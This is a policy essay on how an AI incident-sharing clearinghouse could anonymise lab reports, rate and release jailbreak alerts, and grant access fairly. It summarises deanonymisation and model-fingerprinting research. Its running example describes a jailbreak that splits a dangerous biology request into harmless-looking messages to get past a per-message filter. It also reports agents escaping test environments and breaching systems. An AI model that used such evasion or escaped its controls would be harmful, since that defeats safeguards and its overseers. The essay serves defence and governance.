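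*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes an early trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Anthropic supplied the model, the institute supplied questions about biology, and both had to approve the code before it ran. The test took less than two hours once everything was in place. It was only a rehearsal, because the questions and the model, the old GPT-2, were both public.

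In *Double Blind Evals*, published in November 2026, Trask, Messing and colleagues reported the first test of this kind with real secrets on both sides. They tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers, and no model had processed them before. Staff at AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute also ran its own private questions on the same model.

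The pilot shows that a large developer will put a commercial model into such a system, but the evaluators still had to trust Google. They couldn't inspect all the code, because rebuilding the model with only open-source components would have taken too much work. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. An enclave's protection normally depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against the user, but here the cloud provider belonged to the same company as the model's developer. Competing labs would probably want a different host and an independent verifier. Trask and colleagues found that the legal agreements and code reviews were a bigger obstacle than the computing cost.

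These trials protected model tests, not pooled incident data. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, calls for anonymisation, aggregation and access controls that would let AI developers share incident details without exposing proprietary information. It also suggests a dedicated organisation to coordinate the sharing.

An enclave may be more trouble than it saves for a single quarterly total, which a trusted employee could add up in a spreadsheet. An enclave would be more useful for lab B's flaw. The clearinghouse could run B's attack on the other labs' unreleased models without showing those labs the prompts or seeing their weights, and tell each lab privately whether its model failed. A lab whose model failed would need to see how the attack works to fix the model, so the clearinghouse would then have to hand over text that B's engineers wrote.

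## Removing identity from incident reports and model transcripts

An incident report or transcript can reveal which lab it came from even after the clearinghouse deletes the lab's name. The facts may match a public event, the prose may resemble its author's published work, and the answers in a transcript may sound like the lab's model. Removing every such clue would remove most of the useful content, so the clearinghouse first has to decide whom it is hiding the source from.

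### Who might look for the source

Rival labs are in the best position to identify which lab sent a report. They receive the report, can query one another's public models, and employ one another's former staff. Each also knows that it didn't send the report itself, so if there are six labs, a rival's blind guess is right one time in five, compared with one in six for an outsider.

Regulators may already hold a mandatory report on the same event, with a date and company name they can match to the anonymised report. People suing B know when the harm happened and which product caused it, and a court may give them B's internal files. The public has no inside information, but journalists can compare a report with what the labs have published.

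According to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), such matching is easier when the list of candidates is short and the source is likely to be on it. NASA (2021) removes the names of companies as well as people from aviation reports, and each report is then one of more than 100,000 a year. An AI clearinghouse has only six candidates, and everyone knows that the source is one of them.

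### Facts that lead back to the lab

If the clearinghouse deleted OpenAI's name from an account of the Hugging Face incident, anyone who read the news in July could put it back. Such public accounts are now common. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), a paper on penalties for AI misbehaviour, cites two September news stories about OpenAI, one on a "wiki incident" and one on agents that had again escaped from a test environment. It also cites OpenAI's own report on an agent that used DNS, the internet's address system, to reach an outside chatbot. Reports of less famous events can also identify the lab through details such as the day a product went offline or a feature that only one lab offers.

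AI agents can cheaply match anonymised profiles to real people. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, removed the identifying details from their profiles and asked an agent with web search to identify them. The agent named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These people had never tried to hide their identities, which probably made them easier to find.

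Researchers have had less success identifying people from genuinely anonymous text. Anthropic has published 1,250 interviews about using AI at work, with the names removed. An earlier study by Tianshi Li identified 6 of 24 scientists who had described specific projects. Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of 33 with an estimated precision of 82%, though they could not check their matches against the true identities. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) went through all 1,250 interviews and verified only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Incident reports probably resemble the scientists' interviews more than the average interview, because they describe unusual technical work.

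Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public profiles, so they knew the correct identity behind each one. They tested 15 AI model set-ups, and the best five each identified 47% to 48% of the people. Six of the set-ups were right on 89% to 97% of the answers they marked as confident, so an attacker can tell which answers to trust.

Wen and Li then used standard software to mask names, places and organisations in 143 of the interviews. At least one set-up still identified the person in 85% of them. The remaining clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a time span.

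### The style of the people who write

A report can expose its author even if it contains no identifying details. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) reports a test on 15,136 anonymous, never-published reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them, with no web search and no list of candidates. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving the model the conference's list of 3,672 reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%. A list of the safety staff at six labs would be much shorter, which could make authors easier to identify.

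The results depend heavily on how much an author has published. Fable 5.2 named 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar and none by people it rated as unknown. The journalist Kelsey Piper reports in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised her from unpublished drafts and even from schoolwork. But the model could not identify people who had published nothing under their own names, according to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026). Safety researchers often publish papers and blog posts, and a reader who recognises a researcher usually knows their lab.

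Self-citations make writers easier to identify. In a separate set of public peer reviews, Fable 5.2 identified 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't. An engineer who refers to an in-house method leaves the same kind of clue.

Reports by the same author can also be linked to each other. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, found that language models can pick out texts by the same author from tens of thousands, with accuracy well above chance. A rival could use this to group several reports by one engineer, and an identifying detail left in one report would then reveal who wrote them all.

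### The style of the model

Unlike aviation reports, transcripts contain text written by the product itself, which can reveal which model it is. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models (from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and DeepSeek) and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the remaining 1,000. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

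Word choice accounted for much of the classifier's accuracy. It still reached 88.9% when the researchers removed punctuation and shuffled the words. It reached 73.1% when they hid all the words and left only the headings, lists and bold type. About 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) of an answer were enough for nearly full accuracy, so cutting a transcript down to a short excerpt does little to hide the model's identity.

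Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, ran a similar test on eight newer model families. Their accuracy was lower, but still several times better than chance after heavy editing:

| Treatment of the text | Sun and colleagues (five models, chance 20%) | Modarres and colleagues (eight models, chance 12.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 81% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91% | 72% |
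| Translation into Chinese | 92% | Not tested |
| Paraphrase, then removal of formatting, capitals and punctuation | Not tested | 56% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58% | Not tested |

Rivals could usually identify Lab B from its unreleased model's text, even with no samples of that model to train on, because new models resemble their predecessors. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, trained classifiers on one version of each of five model families and tested them on later versions. The accuracy of Sun and colleagues' method fell from 99.6% to 72%, while a new method reached 84%.

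Attackers may not need a classifier. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 who had written each text, and it named the right lab for almost all texts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, but for only 35% of texts by eight other labs' models. It also attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude, possibly because Kimi's developer had trained it on Claude's outputs. An anonymous transcript could therefore be attributed to the wrong lab and damage one that had nothing to do with the flaw.

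AI agent logs can reveal a model's identity through its actions as well as its writing style. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports identifying coding agents from their recorded steps nearly 90% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. In *Known By Their Actions* (2026), a classifier given only agents' actions on a web page distinguished 14 models, scoring up to 96% on a combined measure of precision and recall.

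All these tests used ordinary tasks. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) notes that attribution is sensitive to the prompt and the model's settings. A model may write unusually during a jailbreak, so the true figure for lab B's transcript could be lower, but it would be unwise to rely on that with only six candidates.

### Countermeasures and their cost

The clearinghouse should start by deleting names, exact dates, account numbers and internal code names, because recipients rarely need them. In tests by Wen and Li, masking names reduced the attackers' average success only from 75% to 62%. Removing the phrases that a model had learned to recognise from earlier attacks reduced it to 35%, although these phrases made up only 2.6% of the text. But revealing phrases are often informative. In an incident report, they might describe the tool an agent misused or the unusual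 task that triggered the misuse, and without them, a recipient doesn't know what to test.

Wen and Li also replaced true details with false ones, which reduced success to 34%. A clearinghouse shouldn't do this, because engineers would look for the wrong problem and the false details could point to an innocent lab.

Generalising keeps more of the story. A report can replace a product name with "a coding agent" and a date with "the spring". *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents, recommends leaving narrative text out of standard reports and using categories broad enough that each contains a sufficient number of reports. As with statistics, the clearinghouse should count labs, not reports, in each category. But recipients then lose the combination of details that explains a failure. If a filter fails only when a memory feature is switched on, the category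 "filter failure" is almost no use to them.

Paraphrasing is better at hiding who wrote a text than which model produced it. Desai and colleagues had a model rewrite 398 private peer reviews, and the share of authors that two models could name fell from about 41% to 15%. The drop was much smaller for research papers, from 35% to 31% for one model, because the subject matter reveals who wrote them. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026) confirmed in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* that people can make their texts harder to attribute by disguising their style, but found that the original study probably overstated the effect.

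A clearinghouse analyst can avoid most of the risk that writing style will identify the staff who wrote a report by writing a new account from the fields of the intake form. This doesn't work for attack prompts, because their exact wording may be what gets past the safeguard. If a paraphrased prompt fails, the recipient may wrongly conclude that its model is safe.

To remove the model's own style, the clearinghouse has to replace the transcript. It can describe the pattern in words, or reproduce the flaw on an open model, which anyone can download and run, so that the new transcript has that model's style. It should use the same open model for every report so that the choice of model doesn't help identify the lab. But some flaws won't reproduce, and failure rates from one model don't apply to another. Lab B's flaw is in its conversation filter, so the analysts would also have to build a simple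 filter around the open model, and recipients would see how that filter fails instead of Lab B's.

The last option is to wait until several labs have reported the same flaw. The warning then describes a shared problem, so being one of its sources is less embarrassing. But the wait can be long. If each of the other five labs had a 10% chance per month of finding and reporting the flaw, it would take nearly two and a half months on average for one of them to do so, and nearly five months for two. Attackers could find the flaw in the meantime, and the clearinghouse would never issue a warning about a flaw that only B noticed. The clearinghouse can shorten the wait by running the attack on the other labs' models itself, if they allow it.

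### An identification test before release

Staff who edit a report already know its source, so they will overlook clues however careful they are. An independent team should therefore try to name the source before the clearinghouse releases anything. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li and Li, 2026) provides a precedent with its anonymisation method, AURA, which masks the risky parts of a text, writes replacements, and chooses between versions using simulated attackers and a check on usefulness.

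The team would get the edited report, the list of six labs, web search and samples of each lab's public model outputs. It should include people who have worked at frontier labs, because rivals will have such people too. It would give its answer to the employee who keeps the list of contributors, and only that employee would mark it.

The clearinghouse could first test its editing method on 30 old reports, five from each of the six labs, by asking a tester to name the lab behind each one. A random guess would be right one time in six, so one correct answer doesn't prove that the editing failed. The tester has to beat chance across the whole set. The labs need to be equally represented because if lab A had supplied 12 of the 30 reports, a tester who always answered "A" would score 40% without finding any clues.

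Random guessing gets 5 of the 30 right on average, and 9 or more about one time in twenty. With a pass mark of 8 or fewer correct answers, the clearinghouse would wrongly approve the method 29% of the time if the team can identify a third of the reports on average. Lowering the mark to 6 cuts that risk to 8%. The stricter mark also rejects a safe method 22% of the time, but a wrong rejection only leads to more editing, while a wrong approval can expose a contributor.

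For each new report, the testers could divide 100 points among the six labs by how likely each seems, and explain why. The clearinghouse might hold back any report in which one lab gets more than 40 points, even if it's the wrong lab, since readers would blame that lab too. Analysts can use the testers' explanations to decide what to edit next. If AI models act as testers, the clearinghouse must set a separate limit for each model. Wen and Li found that answers marked "high" confidence were right over 89% of the time for some models but only 44% of the time for another.

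The models best at recognising style come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so testing a report on them through their normal services would send it to companies that may be its recipients. The clearinghouse could run open models on its own computers, but these are weaker at this task: on the conference reviews, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash identified 5% of the reviewers, while Fable 5.2 identified 55%. The clearinghouse would need a protected version of a leading model, or human experts to make up the difference.

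A pass is also weak evidence that future models will be unable to identify people. Fable 5.2 named 31% of the users whose Reddit comments it was given, while a model Anthropic had released less than two months earlier named 17%. Nobody can recall a report once it is released, so contributors should know that their anonymity may not last.

### Lab B's transcript, before and after

The clearinghouse holds one shortened example from B's transcript, with the biological details already removed. Its analysts could turn it into the following:

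| Part of the example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | The words of one of B's testers | A description: each message looks harmless, and none reveals the overall aim |
| Model's answers | A few hundred words by B's model, in its usual layout | An open model's answers in a harmless exercise, in which the user pieces together a made-up secret |
| Refusals | B's standard wording | "The model refuses the direct request" |
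| Screening | A warning notice from B's product | "The filter judges each message mainly by itself" |
| Setting | A date and the name of a product feature | "A long conversation with a chatbot" |

Other labs can still learn what kind of conversation to test and what kind of fix to try. They can't replay the original attack, so they have to write their own versions, and a weak version could give them false confidence. The clearinghouse can't solve this by letting them try the attack on B's model over an anonymous connection, because the model's answers could identify it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a tool, LLMmap, that distinguished 42 model versions with eight questions.

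B's later actions can also reveal its identity, however carefully the report is edited. Once the other labs know the pattern, they can try it on every public model. If B has already repaired its filter, its models may be the only ones that resist, and the others will guess that the report came from B. B shouldn't delay a safety fix to protect its anonymity, but it could ask the clearinghouse to warn everyone before the fix goes live.

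### When to promise confidentiality instead

The clearinghouse should promise anonymity only for reports that pass the identification test. These will mostly describe patterns, flaws shared by several labs, or general lessons. It should promise confidentiality instead when recipients need the original transcript or agent log, when the event is already public, when only one lab has the feature in question, or when a warning is too urgent to test. Confidentiality means that the clearinghouse won't name the source, that the contributor knows others may work it out, and that recipients accept limits on how they use the report.

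Those limits should restrict the report to named safety staff and forbid them from trying to identify the source or using the report commercially. Breaches would be hard to detect from outside, so the report has to omit B's commercial details even when recipients have signed a contract.

The ban on looking for the source also has to cover the recipients' AI tools. When Wen and Li instructed models not to identify anyone, the models' average success rate at identifying people fell from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name during its search. An engineer who asks an AI agent to help fix a flaw could learn the source without meaning to, so recipients should switch off web search for such work.

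A court can still order disclosure, so every extra copy of the transcript adds to B's risk. B could reasonably accept that risk for labs that need the original transcript to repair filters that failed the test. The other members need only the edited version.

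## Releasing findings: who learns what, and when

Once the clearinghouse has edited lab B's report, it must decide who gets which version and how soon. Competition authorities are most comfortable with old data averaged across several firms, and the Agri Stats settlement requires both for much of what that company sells. But a lab whose filter has the same flaw as B's needs a specific warning within days.

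The clearinghouse can avoid most of this conflict by running two separate streams:

| | Technical alerts | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Content | One flaw, how to test for it and how to fix it | Totals and averages across the labs |
| Timing | Within days | At least three months after the quarter ends |
| Commercial details | None | None, and each figure must pass the disclosure rules |
| Readers | People who can fix the flaw or limit the harm | Anyone |
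| Main legal argument | Technical details don't help a rival predict prices, output or launches | The figures are old and don't reveal any one lab's number |

The clearinghouse needs rules to keep its alerts separate from its published statistics. When it sends an alert, it shouldn't mention that the alert is the third of its kind this month, because that is a current statistic. It should leave flaws that some labs have yet to fix out of the published totals, because attackers would see a sudden rise as a sign that there is a flaw to look for.

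### Distillation data fits neither stream

Some information is both urgent and commercially sensitive. To spot an organised attempt to copy its model, a lab has to look at who its customers are and how they use the model. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on April 6 that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect adversarial distillation.

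The exchange seems to have been narrow. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes Meserole's testimony that antitrust law had made the Forum's members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) explains that the 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity does not cover information that reveals business details or affects prices. Evidence of distillation can include large amounts of user data, so the labs can't be sure the statement covers it. The public accounts give no figures for how much copying the exchange has stopped.

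Drawing on work by the Center for a New American Security, Just Security lists account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts as data that would help. A hash is a scrambled version of a text that lets two firms check whether they hold the same text without showing it to each other. Network origins and hashed prompts reveal little about a lab's business, but account details can identify its customers.

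A clearinghouse could handle account details by running a matching service. Each lab would submit hashed identifiers for its suspicious accounts, and the clearinghouse would tell a lab only when one of its own entries also appeared on another lab's list. A lab would therefore learn nothing about people who weren't already its customers. The clearinghouse would have to keep the lists secret, because a lab with a rival's list could hash the identifiers of likely customers and look for matches.

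Each lab should then decide alone whether to block an account, because a joint decision would be an agreement on whom to supply. Just Security also discusses a plan in which labs jointly limit early access to their new models, since a copier needs access to only one of them. Such a plan could look like an agreement to restrict output, so the clearinghouse should keep it out of both streams.

### The US government's threat feed

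Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) shows that a fast alert stream can disappoint even when the law protects its users. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has run this free service since 2016. Companies and public bodies use it to exchange machine-readable indicators, technical signs of an attack or a weakness. Software flags personal data in each submission, and analysts remove it unless it relates directly to the threat.

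The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), from the watchdog of the Department of Homeland Security, gives these figures:

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
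| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of indicators depends more on a few large contributors than on the threats themselves. It fell sharply in 2022 because a federal body that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 mainly because one private cybersecurity platform joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the feed open to all participants. The service costs about $1 million a month, which came to roughly $114,000 per participant in 2024.

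Quality was a problem before participation fell. Federal and private users told the DHS Office of Inspector General that most indicators lacked the context they needed to act (*Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act*, 2022). A company can't tell from an internet address alone who is using it, against whom or how urgent the threat is. The inspector general blamed limited software and too few staff, and had found the same problems two years earlier. In the 2025 review, the participants who gave feedback called the service useful, but only 10 of the 135 the inspector general approached replied.

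Companies left even though the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share such data. Legal protection may be necessary for a sharing scheme, but it clearly isn't enough to keep companies in one. The protections could also lapse. A stopgap keeps them in place only until December 11, 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). AI labs would gain little from an extension alone because, according to Just Security, the act is too focused on traditional cybersecurity to cover the risks of AI models.

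Meserole wants channels for AI risks to focus on "signal rather than volume", and the history of AIS supports this. A clearinghouse does better to send twenty useful alerts a year than thousands that its members ignore.

### Rating the flaw

The clearinghouse should first judge for itself how urgent a report is, because a contributor may play down an embarrassing flaw or exaggerate a minor one to earn credit. The Forum's new scale can help rate cyber jailbreaks. For other flaws, analysts can ask how much harm an attacker could do, how much skill the attack takes, how many labs are likely to have the flaw and whether anyone is already exploiting it.

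The rating should set a deadline for the alert. If attackers are already using a flaw to get serious help with weapons, the alert should go out within hours, even if the clearinghouse has not had time to hide the source properly. If a flaw is serious but nobody seems to be exploiting it, the alert can wait two or three days for editing and the identification test. Minor findings can go into a monthly bulletin. Lab B's flaw belongs in the middle group because it concerns biology and works more than half the time, but B has seen no sign of attackers using it.

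### Screening for information hazards

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a screening method for government AI safety institutes that want to share information with their counterparts abroad. The institute checks whether the information includes anything proprietary and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. If neither applies, it shares the information by default. If either applies, it doesn't share with the whole network, though it might still tell one trusted ally. Unclear cases need individual judgement.

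Definitions of an AI incident are clearly suitable for sharing. It is less clear whether detailed evaluation methods are, because they can include ways of drawing dangerous abilities out of a model. Detailed reports of cyber incidents at the labs should not be shared. Thurnherr would withhold test results from the network before a model's release and treat sharing them afterwards as a judgement call.

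B's jailbreak would fail the second question, yet the other labs need to know about it. The method was not designed for recipients whose own products have the same flaw, so a clearinghouse should add a third question about what the recipient can do to reduce the harm. It should also screen each part of a report separately. A lab can usually test its filter with the general pattern of the attack, and needs the working prompts only if that fails.

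The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each organisation that holds the working prompts has a 1% chance of leaking them, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%, with 6 organisations and about 45% with 60. But if attackers have a 10% chance each month of finding the flaw on their own, withholding it from six labs for a month is more dangerous than telling them. Telling the other 54 organisations is worthwhile only if they can do something useful with the prompts.

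### Choosing a tier

Cybersecurity staff already have a common set of labels for tiered release. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from an international association of incident response teams, defines four, one of which has a stricter version:

| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use for lab B's flaw |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The original transcript |
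| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The edited alert |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know | None |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider community, but not through public channels | Advice on the fix, for other developers and researchers |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The general lesson and later statistics |

Some of the default sharing rules in the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) are wrong for AI labs. TLP:AMBER lets a recipient inform its clients so that they can protect themselves. A frontier lab may have a huge number of business clients, and some of them could be attackers, so alerts should normally carry the stricter TLP:AMBER+STRICT label, which limits sharing to the recipient's own organisation. TLP:GREEN allows sharing across the whole cybersecurity community unless the sender defines a narrower one, so the clearinghouse should always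 define one.

Recipients also need the source's permission to share information more widely than its label allows. In an anonymous scheme, they don't know who the source is, and the clearinghouse may later delete its record of the source's identity. The source therefore has to agree in advance to each later stage of release, so that the clearinghouse can give permission on the source's behalf.

The protocol doesn't say what recipients may do with the information. Its labels also don't override freedom-of-information laws, so a government body that receives an alert might have to publish it. Meserole has asked for clear rules on when information that companies volunteer to agencies can become public, and the clearinghouse should settle this before it sends an agency anything more restricted than TLP:CLEAR.

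### Giving nobody a head start

A lab that hears about a flaw two days before its rivals can fix its own product, test the attack on theirs and tell customers which ones failed. The clearinghouse should therefore send each alert to all six labs at the same moment, including the contributor, because leaving it out would reveal it as the source. The clearinghouse could send an encrypted file in advance, then release the key to everyone at a fixed time.

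Public announcements need similar care. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the security firm Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular regarded the breaches as a single issue, but the companies disclosed them separately, with Google last. Readers could easily have mistaken one shared problem for four unrelated ones. The first lab to disclose also gets the most attention, which gives each lab a reason to wait.

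A clearinghouse could set one date for publishing a joint account of the shared cause. Any lab should still be free to speak earlier, especially to warn a victim. An agreement to stay silent about a defective product would hurt customers and be hard to defend under competition law.

### Telling a government first

Sometimes the labs can't fix a problem by themselves. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The government had already referred to the discoveries in its own announcement on December 2.

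OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to their cryptography findings and withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms. They said that the newer US post-quantum standards don't have the weaknesses they found, and urged everyone to switch to those standards sooner. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that no catastrophe is imminent.

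This was a sensible way to handle a flaw in a standard that already had a replacement, because defenders can switch without knowing how the attack works. But outsiders can't check how serious the weaknesses are, or whether the companies reported them as promptly as they say. Both companies plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027 and know which of their systems are most exposed, while other organisations have to guess. The secrecy may also not last long, since the companies point out that labs outside America do such research too.

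The same approach wouldn't work as well for lab B. If the clearinghouse publicly advised developers to screen whole conversations, attackers could guess that splitting a request into pieces gets past some filters. The labs can repair those filters themselves, so the clearinghouse has no reason to tell a government days before them. A government testing institute could receive the alert at the same time.

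### Time to fix

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately, allows a set time for a fix and then publishes. The deadline stops the maker from ignoring the report. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes after 45 days. Google's Project Zero team normally gives makers 90 days, or 7 if attackers are already using the flaw. If the maker meets the 90-day deadline, the team usually holds back the technical details for another 30 days so users can install the fix.

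AI labs run their most capable models on their own servers, so a new filter protects all users immediately. This gives them one advantage over ordinary software makers, but in other ways the system suits AI badly.

*Several labs may have the same flaw.* The usual arrangement between one finder and one maker doesn't protect labs A, D and E if lab B fixes its filter and publishes an explanation while they are still exposed. The clearinghouse has to set one timetable for all of them, and the slowest lab can then delay the others.

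*A jailbreak may have no complete fix.* A programmer can often remove a software bug completely, but a new filter usually only makes a jailbreak less likely to work. An attack with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. The clearinghouse therefore has to define "fixed" as a maximum success rate, measured with attacks that its analysts reword for each test. 300 failed attempts in a row show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. A lab may also need other defences, such as suspending accounts after repeated attempts.

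*Nobody can recall open weights.* Once a developer releases a model for download, it can't update the copies people already have. Users can also run the model without the developer's filters and cheaply train away its refusals, as Just Security notes. An alert can still help the developer with its next release, as well as companies that host the current model. But fixes to closed models help only for a limited time, because open models catch up. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capability, compared with 6 to 10 months in 2025.

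For flaws in models that labs run themselves, a reasonable rule would give a lab 7 days to test and 30 days to fix, with an extension to 90 days if it shows real progress. The clearinghouse shouldn't publish a working attack when the time runs out, because a repair may still be incomplete and the public would bear the harm. It could put pressure on a slow lab by reporting the delay to its board or a regulator, if the membership terms allow this.

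### Limits on use, and how to catch breaches

A clearinghouse can adopt the Forum's list of permitted uses, but it also needs ways to catch breaches. Leaks are the easiest to trace, because the clearinghouse can log who opens each file and give each reader a slightly different copy. If eight sentences each have two equally accurate wordings, there are 2⁸ = 256 versions, more than enough for six labs with five readers each. The method fails if the leaker paraphrases the text, or if two readers compare copies and remove the differences.

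Misuse of an alert leaves less evidence when it stays inside a lab. If a sales team uses an alert against a rival, customers and former employees may report it, but an outsider would rarely notice engineers using it to improve an unrelated feature.

Recipients can also carry the burden of proof. A bill introduced in Congress in July, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would protect AI companies from antitrust claims only if they could prove that they acted in good faith and solely to address the listed risks. They would also need reasonable internal controls to stop staff from using the information for other purposes. Just Security considers abuse highly unlikely under these rules, though its authors advised on the bill and support it. A clearinghouse could write the same duty into its contracts and require each lab to record who read an alert and what they changed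 as a result. An auditor could then check a sample of these records. A determined cheat could falsify them, but they would make it harder for a company to claim that a misuse was accidental.

### Publishing, correcting and recalling

Once the labs have fixed a flaw, the clearinghouse can publish the defence and leave out the attack prompts. FAR.AI did something similar when it launched its leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the standard consists entirely of defences that developers already use in their own products. A developer can adopt such a standard without seeing the attacks that led to it.

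Some alerts will turn out to be wrong. An attack may work only on the clearinghouse's test model, or a recommended fix may block students' ordinary biology questions. Each alert therefore needs a number and a version, and the clearinghouse needs a list of recipients so that it can send them all the correction. It can withdraw bad advice and ask people to delete a file, but they will still know about any attack they have read, which is another reason to release the prompts last and to the fewest people.

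Corrections to statistics bring back the risk of differencing, because readers can subtract the new total from the old one. Publishing corrections together once a year is safer.

### A timetable for lab B

In this invented timetable for 2027, the filters of labs A, D and E turn out to have B's flaw.

| Date | What happens | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| January 11 | B submits its form | Intake staff learn about the flaw. Only the keeper of the contributor list knows that B sent it. |
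| January 12 | Analysts reproduce the flaw, rate it and edit the report. Testers fail to identify B. | Nobody outside the clearinghouse |
| January 13 | The alert goes out at 15:00 UTC | All six labs and a government testing institute get the pattern, a harmless demonstration and the fix (TLP:AMBER+STRICT) |
| January 20 | The labs finish testing. A, D and E fail, and the edited version isn't enough for their repairs. | With B's consent, named engineers at those three labs get the original transcript through the clearinghouse (TLP:RED) |
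| February 12 | A and D pass a retest. E's new filter misses a reworded attack. | Each lab gets only its own result, and E gets an extension |
| March 12 | E passes. The clearinghouse deletes its record that B was the source. | Smaller developers and approved researchers get the pattern and the fix (TLP:GREEN) |
| April 13 | The clearinghouse publishes the general lesson | Everyone learns that filters should consider whole conversations (TLP:CLEAR) |
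| July 1 | Statistics for January to March come out | The flaw adds one to the quarterly total (TLP:CLEAR) |

B can switch on its own fix soon after January 13 without standing out. Its only protection from the engineers who read the original transcript is a promise of confidentiality.

The weakest part of this timetable is the two-month wait for smaller developers. Any of them that uses the same kind of filter and accepts the same limits on use should get the January alert.

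The clearinghouse must also be ready to abandon the timetable. If someone posted the attack online on January 25, keeping it secret would no longer protect anyone. The clearinghouse should then tell all the labs to switch on temporary defences, such as blocking long conversations about dangerous biology, and send the fix to every developer it can reach that day.

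## Who gets access, and at what price

In the timetable for lab B's flaw, six labs got the warning in January and most smaller developers waited until March. Choices like that affect who can sell a safe model. If the clearinghouse's members are also the market leaders, outsiders will suspect them of withholding warnings to stay ahead, and a court might agree. The usual remedy is to offer access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

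### What FRAND means for a safety warning

FRAND comes from technical standards. A phone must follow the 5G standard to use a 5G network, and following the standard requires inventions that many companies have patented. Before engineers settle on a standard, each of these inventions competes with alternatives. Afterwards, everyone who follows the standard needs it, so the patent's owner could charge far more. Standards bodies therefore usually ask owners to promise to license their patents on FRAND terms to anyone who wants to follow the standard.

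The promise doesn't fix a price, so courts in several countries have had to decide which royalties are reasonable. A clearinghouse can avoid such disputes by publishing its fee formula.

Patent owners often license their patents together through a pool. ICLE notes that members of most pools can still license their own patents separately, so a customer who finds the pool too expensive can go to the owners. The Justice Department treated this freedom as a key safeguard when it reviewed a pool of 5G patents in 2020. A clearinghouse needs the same safeguard, so Lab B should stay free to warn anyone about its own flaw, including companies the clearinghouse has turned away.

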